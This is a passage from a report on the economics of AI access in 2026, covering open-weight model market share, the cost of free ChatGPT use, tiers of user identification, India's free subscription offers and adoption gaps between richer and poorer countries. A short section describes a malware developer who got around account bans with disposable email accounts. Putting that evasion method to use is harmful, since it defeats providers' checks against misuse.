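| Ramp, US businesses paying for a platform that offers them | August 2026 | 3.6% |

The July figures for tokens and spending come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Together they imply that an open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as other tokens. At those relative prices, open-weight models would account for only about 14% of spending even if they handled half of all tokens. The August token share comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which also reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform that month.

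A few heavily used applications can also raise the open-weight share of tokens without many companies switching. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to about a quarter in July. Most of that gain came from Google, and most of it was in personal assistants and other consumer products. V4 Flash alone processed nearly a fifth of all tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share reached a record 62% on August 22, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June.

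Closed models look dominant when usage is measured by teams rather than tokens. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* ranks models by the share of teams that used them from mid-August to mid-November. Nine of the top ten are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model in first place, at 19%, is listed only as "Jev", with no developer named.

Open-weight models are not always cheap. Their share of Vercel's spending stayed under 4% from April to June and then more than doubled in July. Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's international brand) accounted for more than 90% of that growth. Their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel found that these two were the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models.

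Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, whatever the customer paid, so DeepSeek's price rise in August would increase the open-weight share of spending even if customers' usage stayed the same. Vercel also counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. That leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models and Xiaomi's MiMo, so the true open-weight share of tokens in July was probably higher than 36%.

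Tunguz took the 69.1% from OpenRouter, which attracts users who want to choose among many models. OpenRouter's rankings cover only a small part of the market and, as Tunguz notes in *model release exhaustion*, exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Ramp counts businesses without measuring how much each one uses. Its figure was 3.6% of all the businesses it covers and 6.4% of those that pay for AI. Some of the businesses counted may never use an open-weight model, because these platforms also sell closed ones. But the count misses companies that run open-weight models on their own chips or buy software with one inside it. Few American businesses seem to choose open-weight models directly, but developers of high-volume products often do, and their users may not know it.

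### What customers gain

A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep its prompts private. It can also retrain the model on its own documents and keep the result. But renting three servers to run V4-Pro costs $630,000 a year, which would buy more than 2 trillion tokens of typical agent work at DeepSeek's peak prices. Most customers who want privacy would do better with a smaller model or a host they trust.

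Customers of an open-weight model don't depend on a single supplier either. In June, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. According to Vercel, use returned to almost exactly its old level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using the model that month were new to it. Most of the earlier users had evidently not come back. A government could still stop one host from selling V4-Pro, but customers could switch to another, and for most hosts that would mean changing only a line or two of code.

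An open-weight model is also easier to keep using. When DeepSeek told customers in September that it would serve V4-Pro requests with V4.1 Flash, a plan it later dropped, the announcement affected only customers of its own service. Researchers can study an open-weight model's parameters directly, and others can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, when a closed model may no longer be available.

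### What DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek can't withdraw a model once others have copies. It replaced the April version of V4-Pro in August, but Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* still listed six hosts offering that version in early September, and DeepInfra was still selling it in November. If DeepSeek found a dangerous flaw in the April version, it could fix its own service but could only ask other hosts to stop offering the old one, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could take a closed model offline within minutes.

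DeepSeek also can't see how people use the model through hosts such as Novita and Baseten or on private machines. A closed developer can look for fraud or hacking in its traffic, close the accounts involved and learn from what it finds, but DeepSeek can do this only on its own service.

DeepSeek has no terms of use to enforce on those copies either, because the MIT License requires only that they keep the copyright notice and the license text. Some other developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on certain uses, but a developer can rarely enforce conditions if it can't see who is breaking them.

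DeepSeek also gives up income, since it earns nothing when another host sells V4-Pro. But it had the lowest cost per task of the eight hosts, so publishing the weights has not made its own service uncompetitive.

### Who checks the customers?

Once the weights are public, the hosts are the main companies that can check who uses the model and for what. A host knows which account sent each request, can monitor the traffic and can cut a customer off. Hosts commonly publish acceptable-use rules that forbid illegal activity, but these rules reveal little about how closely anyone checks. Artificial Analysis, whose comparisons buyers rely on, measures hosts' prices, speed, errors and caching but not how they screen customers.

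Competition gives hosts little reason to check customers carefully. A host that asks for identity documents will lose some customers to one that doesn't. If margins are thin, it also has little money to pay people to review suspicious requests. The host bears the whole cost of a check, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed. Marketplaces weaken the checks further, since a host that sells through OpenRouter may deal only with OpenRouter and never learn who the customer is.

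Few companies host the largest models. Tokenmonopoly found 15 hosts of V4-Pro in June, few enough for a government to regulate. But some are Chinese and others American, so no single government could reach them all. Regulating hosts works less well for smaller models. Anyone who can rent one server can run V4.1 Flash, for about $24 an hour at August's H100 rents, and only the company renting out the chips can check that user.

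## ChatGPT without an account: free and subsidized access

Most people who use AI do so through a free chatbot, without seeing a token price or dealing with a host. The most popular is OpenAI's ChatGPT. In early October 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. The great majority pay nothing, so a fall in the cost of tokens changes how much they get for free.

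### What people get for nothing

Until April 2024, new ChatGPT users had to give OpenAI an email address and a phone number, Tech.co reported that month. OpenAI then opened GPT-3.5 to people without an account, at first only in some countries. It promised to block "a wider range of categories" of prompts and answers for these users but did not name the categories, as Willison notes in *OpenAI: Start using ChatGPT instantly*.

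Visitors can still use ChatGPT without an account, now in Europe too. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, they can have only one conversation at a time, and they lose it when they start another. OpenAI asks some people to log in before they can send anything, depending on their location or network.

A free account offers much more. In August, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users and a "Think" button that gives the model more time on hard questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists web search, as well as data analysis, file uploads and image creation, which have separate limits. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) also lists limited use of deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

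Free users get a smaller model than most paying users do. On October 8, OpenAI began moving them from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, about a month after the first GPT-6 models reached paying users. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans got the larger GPT-6 Sol, while users of Go, the cheapest paid plan, got GPT-6 Luna.

Rival chatbots also have free versions. Claude requires an account, while Google lets people try Gemini without signing in. Grok is built into X, and Meta AI is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so many of their users already have accounts. DeepSeek's app and website are free.

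### What a free user costs

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free user, but press reports and leaked figures allow a rough estimate. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users, and infer that free users cost about $4 billion. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs gives more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them paying, which leaves about 850 million free users.

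$4 billion ÷ 850 million = $4.70 per free user per year.

That is a little low, because ChatGPT had fewer users earlier in 2025. Assuming an average of 600 million over the year, the cost was about $6.70 per user, or 56 cents a month. Even if free users had accounted for all of OpenAI's inference costs, which Sacra puts at $8.4 billion for 2025, each would have cost $14 for the year. These figures exclude staff and model training.

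Text alone probably costs much less in 2026. Suppose a free user sends 25 messages a week, and each requires the model to read 2,000 tokens and write 400. At the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna after its July cut ($0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens), a message costs about $0.0009 and a year's messages about $1.15. Images, uploaded files, web searches and longer thinking add to the cost.

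People without accounts cost OpenAI very little. The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to cut the cost of inference by more than half. When they applied it to visitors without an account, OpenAI at one point needed only a couple hundred Nvidia chips to serve all of them. At $3 per chip per hour, 200 chips cost about $5.3 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what free users cost OpenAI in 2025. The Information adds that OpenAI limits how much these visitors can do, so they probably don't use ChatGPT much.

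The timing of the August change suggests that efficiency made it affordable. OpenAI announced unlimited free text chats a week after cutting Luna's price by 80%. Chip rents were rising that summer, so a general chip surplus probably doesn't explain the offer, though OpenAI might have had spare chips of its own.

### Who pays for free use

Paying customers brought in enough money to cover free users' inference in 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports revenue of $13.07 billion from OpenAI's audited accounts. If OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on inference for paying customers and gave Microsoft about 20% of revenue under their revenue-sharing deal, it had about $6 billion left, more than the $4 billion that free users cost.

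But OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which investors covered. It is therefore just as true that investors paid for free use. Without free users, the operating loss would have been about a fifth smaller if revenue had stayed the same. But revenue would probably have been lower, because many subscribers start on the free version.

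Sevilla and colleagues describe free access as OpenAI's main way of advertising its products. As advertising, $4 billion a year comes to $80 for each of 50 million paying subscribers, compared with the $240 a year that a $20 monthly subscription brings in. That looks like a reasonable price per customer, but some of those subscribers would have signed up without a free version, and subscribers to Go pay less. Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, reported in 2026 that OpenAI was struggling to turn free users into paying ones.

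Advertisers now pay part of the cost of free and subsidized access. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and shows them only to Free and Go users, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The $1 billion is an annualized rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, when advertisers spend unusually heavily.

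Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs in 2026. If free users still account for 40% to 50% of that, serving them would cost between $5.6 billion and $7.1 billion, and ads at the $2 billion rate would cover about a third. If efficiency gains in 2026 make inference cheaper than projected, ads would cover a larger share.

Ad revenue varies by user. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* cites an estimate by Similarweb, a web analytics firm, that about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carry an ad, mostly when the user seems to want to buy something. OpenAI earns little from a student asking about algebra or a user in a country where few companies advertise. Their access depends on ad revenue from other users or on another payer, such as the Indian telecom companies that have bundled AI subscriptions with phone plans.

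Users also provide data in exchange for access. OpenAI may train its models on their conversations, depending on their location and settings. Visitors without an account can opt out, but clearing their browser data erases that choice. Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose their ads in December 2025.

Free offers also form habits. In 2026, OpenAI gave four free months of ChatGPT Plus to students verified by SheerID, an outside company. The check lets OpenAI give a discount to people who might pay later without cutting the price for those who already pay.

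Anthropic has less reason to pay for a large free service. Its business customers provide about 80% of its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and it has kept Claude free of ads. Google and Meta can pay for free chatbots with advertising revenue from their other services.

### Subscriptions that lose money on heavy users

With a flat monthly fee, light users help pay for heavy users. ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* cites a warning from the research company Klover.ai that heavy users can cost OpenAI more than the $20 to $200 a month they pay.

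Subscribers who use agents can easily reach the break-even point. The sample job used earlier to compare DeepSeek's prices, which has a million mostly cached tokens, costs $1.95 at GPT-5.5's list prices. A $200 subscription therefore equals the list price of about 100 such jobs, which a programmer who keeps several agents running could finish in a week or two. OpenAI would start losing money somewhat later, because list prices include a margin.

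In 2025, paying customers as a group brought in about $2.90 for each dollar of inference they used, so light subscribers and business customers were paying for the heavy users. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* nevertheless describes AI use as "partially subsidized" and predicts that this will end once investors can examine the accounts. Both can be true, since other customers subsidize heavy users, and investors subsidize all customers if research counts as part of the cost.

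In 2026 developers began charging for agents by usage. Anthropic tightened its usage limits, which annoyed many customers, and from June 15 it charged subscribers full token prices for much of their agent use. An analyst at Morningstar expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions altogether. Some discounts now apply to metered use too. In December, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI offered California public agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half off usage charges.

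These changes are compatible with OpenAI's decision to make free text chats unlimited, because a person chatting can only read and type so fast, while an agent can work all night and one person can run dozens of agents. Ordinary chat is becoming free or nearly free, while customers increasingly pay by the token for long agent jobs. Cheap advice from AI therefore spreads more easily than cheap AI labor, at least on the American developers' own services.

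### Four degrees of identification

The more a chatbot provider knows about a user, the harder it is for that user to return after a ban. A provider can know almost nothing or have a copy of the user's passport.

| What the user provides | What the provider can see | What happens after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Network address, browser details and the current conversation | The provider can block a browser or network, which may also block other people on that network |
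| Email address | All of the account's conversations over time | The user can open a new account with another free address |
| Payment card | Also the payment history and usually a billing country | The provider can refuse the card, but the user may have another card or a stolen one |
| Verified identity | Also a legal name or employer, checked against documents | The provider can refuse the person, who would need to borrow or buy another identity |

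A provider can refuse a dangerous request at any of the four levels, because its filters check the text of the conversation. An account helps it detect misuse split across requests that look harmless on their own. Someone writing malware might ask for one small part at a time, and the provider can see the pattern only if it can connect the conversations. Accounts also let the provider limit each person's use. Without them, it has to set limits by browser or network, and a determined user can change both.

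Requiring an email address does little to stop people who expect to be banned. OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes a malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Requiring a phone number makes this slower and more expensive, although online services rent out numbers for the purpose.

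Requiring a payment card makes it harder for users to return after a ban, but a paid plan also gives them more to misuse. ChatGPT Plus, for example, includes a stronger model and larger allowances for agents. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's Grok to make sexualized images of real women, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. X said this would help hold abusers accountable. The British government objected that the change turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Identifying users makes them easier to trace, but services still need filters that refuse such requests.

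Free users already have access to a fairly capable model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI rates it "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). High is the second-highest level in OpenAI's safety framework and covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. The previous free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had the same rating. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's refusals and on monitoring to limit misuse by free users, since it may know only their email address.

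A provider can also apply stricter rules to an account if it knows or suspects that the user is a child, but it has much less information about the age of someone who visits without one. Wallstreetcn reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on OpenAI's test of whether a model encourages emotional dependence in users under 18, where higher is better, while its predecessor scored 0.927. The European Union designated ChatGPT under its Digital Services Act on August 31, which gives OpenAI four months to start identifying and reducing risks, including those to minors. Mint reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to get this designation.

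### Identity checks for cyber and biology work

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for more than a payment card before they loosen their filters for security and biology work. In February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team, so that OpenAI refuses fewer of their security requests. In April Anthropic announced a Cyber Verification Program for people such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses in their systems. In biology, Anthropic exempts vetted users from some of the filters that block weapons-related questions, and OpenAI has a special-access program for research institutions.

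These programs mostly control how much help a model gives on dangerous subjects, and do less to limit access to the model itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave access first to enterprises in its Trusted Access Program and planned to reach Plus subscribers within days, according to a post quoted in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. After that, anyone with a payment card could use Astra with its ordinary filters on.

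This arrangement puts the burden of proof on a fairly small group. A student who wants help with an essay never has to pass the check, while a security researcher has to show an identity document or work for an approved company. Independent researchers probably lose the most, because they may have good reasons for their requests but no employer to vouch for them.

### Were the banned accounts free or paid?

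In their threat reports, OpenAI and Anthropic describe what banned accounts did and often which country their users seemed to be in, but they don't publish a breakdown by free and paid accounts. Without one, people outside the companies can't work out whether free users are more likely than paying users to misuse the models.

In some cases, it is possible to guess whether anyone paid for access. The data-extortion campaign in Anthropic's August 2025 report used Claude Code, a coding agent that required a subscription or a metered account at the time, so someone had probably paid. The malware developer who used temporary email addresses could have done everything with free accounts.

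A breakdown of banned accounts would also leave out people who use ChatGPT without an account, and it could miss misuse spread over many short conversations, which is harder to notice. It would also need to be compared with the share of users who pay. If 10% of banned accounts were paid, paying users would still be over-represented, because only about 6% of ChatGPT's users paid in Jacobs's figures.

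### Anonymous access or checks?

The strongest reason for anonymous access is that people ask chatbots about things they would not want linked to their name, such as an illness, a violent partner or a debt. Companies can't always keep promises about such records. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI recommends a personal email address for personal use, because an employer controls a work address and a user who loses that address loses the account and its chats.

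For people under repressive governments, a name on file can be dangerous. Using ChatGPT without an account protects them partly, because OpenAI doesn't collect a name that it could hand over. But OpenAI still sees their network address, the text of their conversations may reveal who they are, and the government may see that they visited the site.

Identity and payment checks would also shut people out for reasons unrelated to risk. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have no payment card. These people are disproportionately poor, so requiring a card or document for every chatbot would cut off many of those who could gain most from free advice.

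The case for identity checks depends on how much misuse they would prevent. Without them, a banned anonymous user can return within minutes, so the provider has little to rely on except its filters, which sometimes fail. The malware developer's method would have been much harder to use if each new account had required a new passport. Checks also discourage people who would misuse a model only if they thought nobody could trace them.

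However, an identity check at one company does little if the same help is available elsewhere without one. Anyone who can rent a server can run DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash privately, and many hosts ask only for an email address and a card. Checking identity for a small free model would mostly inconvenience honest users, because attackers could switch to an open-weight model of similar ability. A check on the strongest cyber and biology features protects more, since no open-weight model yet matches them.

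This favors roughly the line OpenAI has drawn, from anonymous text chat to verified identity for the most dangerous help. The weakest part is in the middle, where a disposable email address is enough to use a model that OpenAI rates High. Requiring a phone number again for long or repeated technical work would make mass sign-ups more expensive while letting people with ordinary questions stay anonymous. But it would exclude some people without their own phone, and users in countries where SIM cards are registered to a name would lose their anonymity.

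## India's free subscriptions and access in poorer countries

In India, AI companies gave away subscriptions to their paid plans, in addition to offering free chatbots. Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot answers questions with links to web sources, began in July 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed that autumn. Perplexity and Google distributed their offers through India's two largest phone companies, Airtel and Reliance Jio, while OpenAI offered its plan directly to users.

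| Plan | Free period | Usual price | Open to new claims | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | 12 months | ₹15,000 to ₹17,000 a year | July 2025 to January 16, 2026 | Be an Airtel customer |
| ChatGPT Go | 12 months | ₹399 a month | From November 4, 2025 | Register a card or a UPI account |
| Google AI Pro | 18 months | ₹1,950 a month | October 30, 2025 to October 29, 2026 | Keep a Jio 5G plan of ₹349 or more |

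UPI is India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. ChatGPT Go allowed about ten times as many messages, images and uploads as the free version, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*. Google's plan included its best Gemini model and two terabytes of storage. Jio customers aged 18 to 25 got the plan first, according to Sakshi Post's *Jio and Google Team Up*.

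The companies said their aim was access. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said in India Today NE's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go free for a year to Indian users* that the free year would help more Indians benefit from advanced AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) called the offer a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people.

ChatGPT's app earned only $3.6 million in India from 29 million downloads between May and August 2025, or about 12 cents each, according to Appfigures estimates in Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Go Free in India for a Year*. Full plans from the big AI companies cost around ₹1,900 to ₹2,000 a month, according to Financial Express' *Meta AI vs Grok vs DeepSeek vs Perplexity*. OpenAI said its paid subscriptions in India more than doubled in the month after it launched Go at a fifth of that price. But doubling sales at a fifth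 of the price implies a price elasticity of only about 0.4, so even the cheap plan wasn't going to make India a large source of revenue soon.

The offers began when H100 rents were near their lowest, so spare chips may have made them cheaper to provide. But none of the companies cited spare chips as a reason, and OpenAI and Google kept the free plans running through the 2026 chip shortage.

### What happened when the free periods ended

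The best figures on take-up are for Perplexity. Sensor Tower estimated 56 million downloads in India over the seven months when Airtel's 360 million customers could sign up for free, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). The app's monthly users peaked at 22 million in October 2025, equal to 6% of the number of eligible customers.

By July 2026 it had about 14 million, still more than five times the average before the offer. Sensor Tower's analyst called this resilience, but nearly all the Airtel subscriptions were still free. Each lasted 12 months from activation, so the first expired in mid-July 2026 and the last will expire in January 2027. The 37% fall from the peak therefore happened before most people had to pay.

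Some of that fall may have come from a change in terms. Airtel advertised the plan as needing no card, but Business Today's *From ‘free for a year’ to card on file* reported that Perplexity began asking for one about six months later. Ayushi Singh's *Airtel wraps up Perplexity Pro deal, rolls out new benefit* adds that Perplexity suspended access for some users who had not entered billing details. Airtel said nobody would be charged by default when the free year ended, but according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*, Perplexity did charge people who hadn't canceled.

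Few people in India seem to have started paying for Perplexity through its app. Appfigures estimates that the Indian app brought Perplexity a net income of $156,000 in July 2026, about one cent per monthly user. In the 26 days from July 18, when the first free one-year subscriptions were ending, Sensor Tower found that daily revenue was 9% higher than in the previous 30 days. Applied to the Appfigures total, that increase is roughly $12,000, or about 700 subscriptions at $17 a month, compared with 5.9 million Indian downloads in the offer's first month.

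The true number could be much higher, because app trackers can miss payments made outside the app stores, and Perplexity collected card details through its own billing system. Sensor Tower also can't distinguish former Airtel users from other customers, or satisfied subscribers from people who forgot to cancel. NDTV Profit's *'We Don't Talk About Finances'* reports that, according to chief executive Aravind Srinivas, India is now Perplexity's largest market by users. But at July's rate the Indian app would supply about 0.2% of the $1 billion in annualized revenue he announced in November.

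The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended on November 4, 2026. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI in India, told The Economic Times that the challenge was to turn active users into paying ones. He didn't say how many had paid, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

OpenAI had already begun to discount Go. In August, some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered ₹99 a month for three months (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*). The offer could appear after users said Go cost too much and they would move to Gemini. Others were offered ₹299, and the price returns to ₹399 after the three months, according to The Daily Jagran's *How To Get ChatGPT Go Subscription For Rs 99 Per Month*. OpenAI may have been testing how low a price it needed to keep each customer. That month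 it also announced that it would show ads to Free and Go users in India, and promised that advertisers won't see people's chats (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

Google's results will take longer. The earliest Jio subscriptions run until about the end of April 2027, and people who claimed one in October 2026 could keep it until April 2028 if they stay on a qualifying phone plan.

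### Adoption in rich and poor countries

India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who said the number had doubled since January but gave no total. The Chinese technology site IT Home notes that OpenAI's last count was more than 100 million in February, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, still ranked India behind the United States.

If January's number was also about 100 million, India would have around 200 million weekly users, or 14% of its population. By Altman's ranking, the United States had at least 100 million in February, about 29% of Americans. So India could have the most users even though the average Indian is at most about half as likely as the average American to use ChatGPT.

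Comparisons across countries depend on what counts as use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a six-month period. It adjusts data collected by Microsoft's own software for the devices people use and the number of people online. World Bank researchers used web traffic to estimate the share of internet users who visit ChatGPT. The Anthropic Economic Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use.

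| Measure | Period | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | Second half of 2025 | 24.7% (Global North) | 14.1% (Global South) |
| World Bank, share of internet users on ChatGPT | Spring 2025 | 24% (high income) | 4.7% (lower-middle income), 0.7% (low income) |
| Anthropic, Claude use relative to population | August 2025 | 3.6 (United States) | 0.27 (India), 0.2 (Nigeria) |

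Microsoft measures a gap of less than twofold, while Anthropic measures a gap of about thirteenfold between the United States and India. Microsoft counts everyone who has tried a chatbot equally, but Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, so a programmer who runs it all day adds far more than someone who asks one question. More than half of India's Claude use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Poorer countries therefore seem to be closer to rich ones in how many people have tried AI than in how much they use it. Both measures are also incomplete, since Microsoft's captures use on computers better than on phones, which most Indians use to go online, and Anthropic's covers only its own customers.

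The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries may be closing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming, measured weekly users as a share of each country's online population. By May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But the poorest countries started from a very low base, so the gap in percentage points could still be as wide as before.

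### Price as a share of income

GDP per person in 2024 was roughly $2,700 in India, $1,100 in Nigeria and $86,000 in the United States, which gives an average monthly income of about $225, $92 and $7,170. The table shows what share of monthly income each purchase would take if the price were the same everywhere, with ₹399 converted at ₹90 to the dollar.

| Purchase | Price | India | Nigeria | United States |
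|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go for a month, at the Indian price | $4.43 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| A full subscription for a month | $20 | 8.9% | 22% | 0.3% |
| A million input tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| A million output tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

The United Nations' target for affordable basic internet access is 2% of monthly income. In India, Go alone would use up that 2%, and the ₹349 phone plan takes another 1.7%. These shares are based on average income, so they are higher for most people, who earn less than the average. OpenAI varies its price by country to some extent and charges Americans $8 a month for Go, but that is only 0.1% of an average American's income.

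Tokens are much more affordable than subscriptions. The light user described earlier needs about ten cents' worth of tokens a month at Luna's list price, or 0.1% of average income in Nigeria. But few people buy tokens directly, so Nigerians benefit mainly when low token prices allow a company to offer a better free chatbot.

### Electricity, phones and payment cards

About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, including about 87 million in Nigeria, according to the international agencies that track energy access. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones.

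Most people who don't use mobile internet live in areas with coverage. GSMA, the trade body for mobile networks, estimated that in 2025 about 300 million people had no coverage and about 3.1 billion had coverage but didn't use mobile internet. The price of a phone is one reason. A $50 smartphone would cost more than half of an average month's income in Nigeria and over a fifth in India. India has more than 700 million smartphone users, about half its population, so the other half could not easily have used any of the three offers. Google's offer was open to even fewer people because it required a 5G plan.

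People who can afford a subscription may still have no way to pay for it. The UPI payment system largely solves this problem in India, but it doesn't help people in Nigeria, where several large banks stopped their naira cards from working for foreign online purchases in the early 2020s and began restoring them only in 2025.

Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India* listed 89 countries where Go was on sale in late 2025, including Madagascar and Afghanistan, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT at all in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. DeepSeek fills part of this gap. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek can spread where a cheaper American subscription would not, because its app needs neither a payment card nor an American company's approval.

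### Languages that need more tokens

Prabhjeet Singh's main concern for India's next group of users is language. He said that English isn't the main language of most of the country, and that OpenAI is concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, voice, and products for cheap Android phones.

Models tend to answer less accurately in languages with little training text. OpenAI had professional translators translate MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, into 14 languages. In 2024, its GPT-4o model answered about 89% of the questions correctly in English and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months later, scored about 91% and 74%, narrowing the gap from 27 points to 17. It still gave nearly three times as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in English, for the same price. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further.

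The same text can also take more tokens in some languages. A tokenizer, which splits text for a model, has a fixed vocabulary of pieces that were common in the text used to build it. A frequent English word is usually one piece, while a Hindi word may break into several, sometimes into fragments of a single letter. Customers who pay by the token then pay more for the same sentence and wait longer for the answer.

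When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it published a comparison of its old and new tokenizers on the same short greeting in 20 languages.

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Hindi | 90 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Gujarati | 145 tokens | 33 tokens |

At a given token price, the Hindi greeting cost 3.3 times as much as the English one with the old tokenizer and 1.3 times as much with the new one. For Gujarati the ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.4. OpenAI chose the sentence, so the ratios for ordinary text may be higher. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) compared translations of the same sentences on older tokenizers and found that token counts differed by up to 15 times, with the highest counts in languages that have few speakers online. Developers can remove most of this penalty for a large language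 such as Hindi by giving it more of the tokenizer's vocabulary, but they have less commercial reason to do so for a small one.

### A route to access, or a captured market?

One argument for the free offers is that they attracted users quickly. Perplexity's app had more Indian downloads in July 2025 than in the previous six months combined. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed broadly steady during this surge, so the offer seems to have added users rather than taken them from those two rivals. For a student who could never afford ₹2,000 a month, 18 months of free access to Google's best model is a real gain, though access alone doesn't show how much the model improves learning or income.

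The offers mostly moved people from limited AI tools to better ones, since anyone with a smartphone could already use ChatGPT's free version or Meta AI, which is free inside WhatsApp. They did nothing for Indians without a phone.

Critics see the free offers as a way to gain market share. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the Indian digital policy site MediaNama, said in a Rest of World report, republished by Scroll.in, that the Airtel deal kept Perplexity competitive and helped it raise more money. The report also mentions Free Basics, Facebook's plan to give Indians free access to a small set of websites. India's telecom regulator blocked that plan in 2016 by banning phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the content. That rule doesn't clearly apply to the AI offers, because they leave the rest of the internet open and provide a free subscription rather than cheaper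 data.

The argument that free subscriptions lock in users is weaker than the argument that they hurt Indian competitors. Users can switch chatbots in a minute, and OpenAI's ₹99 offers suggest that it worries they will. An Indian company that wants to sell its own chatbot has to compete with free foreign products for a year or more. According to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*, Perplexity chose India partly because it had relatively few local AI startups, particularly in search. The foreign companies also get conversations in Indian languages, which they may be able to train on. Text in those languages is scarce, so a local developer would struggle to collect as much.

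Cheap tokens affect Indian firms differently depending on what they make. A startup such as Sarvam AI, which the government chose in 2025 to build an Indian language model, has to recover its training costs while competing with rivals that can give their models away. A company that builds a Tamil tutoring app on someone else's model gains from every price cut and can use open-weight models if it doesn't want to depend on an American supplier. It could still lose its customers if a free general chatbot teaches Tamil speakers well enough.

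## Trials of AI tutors, advisers and clinical aids in poorer countries

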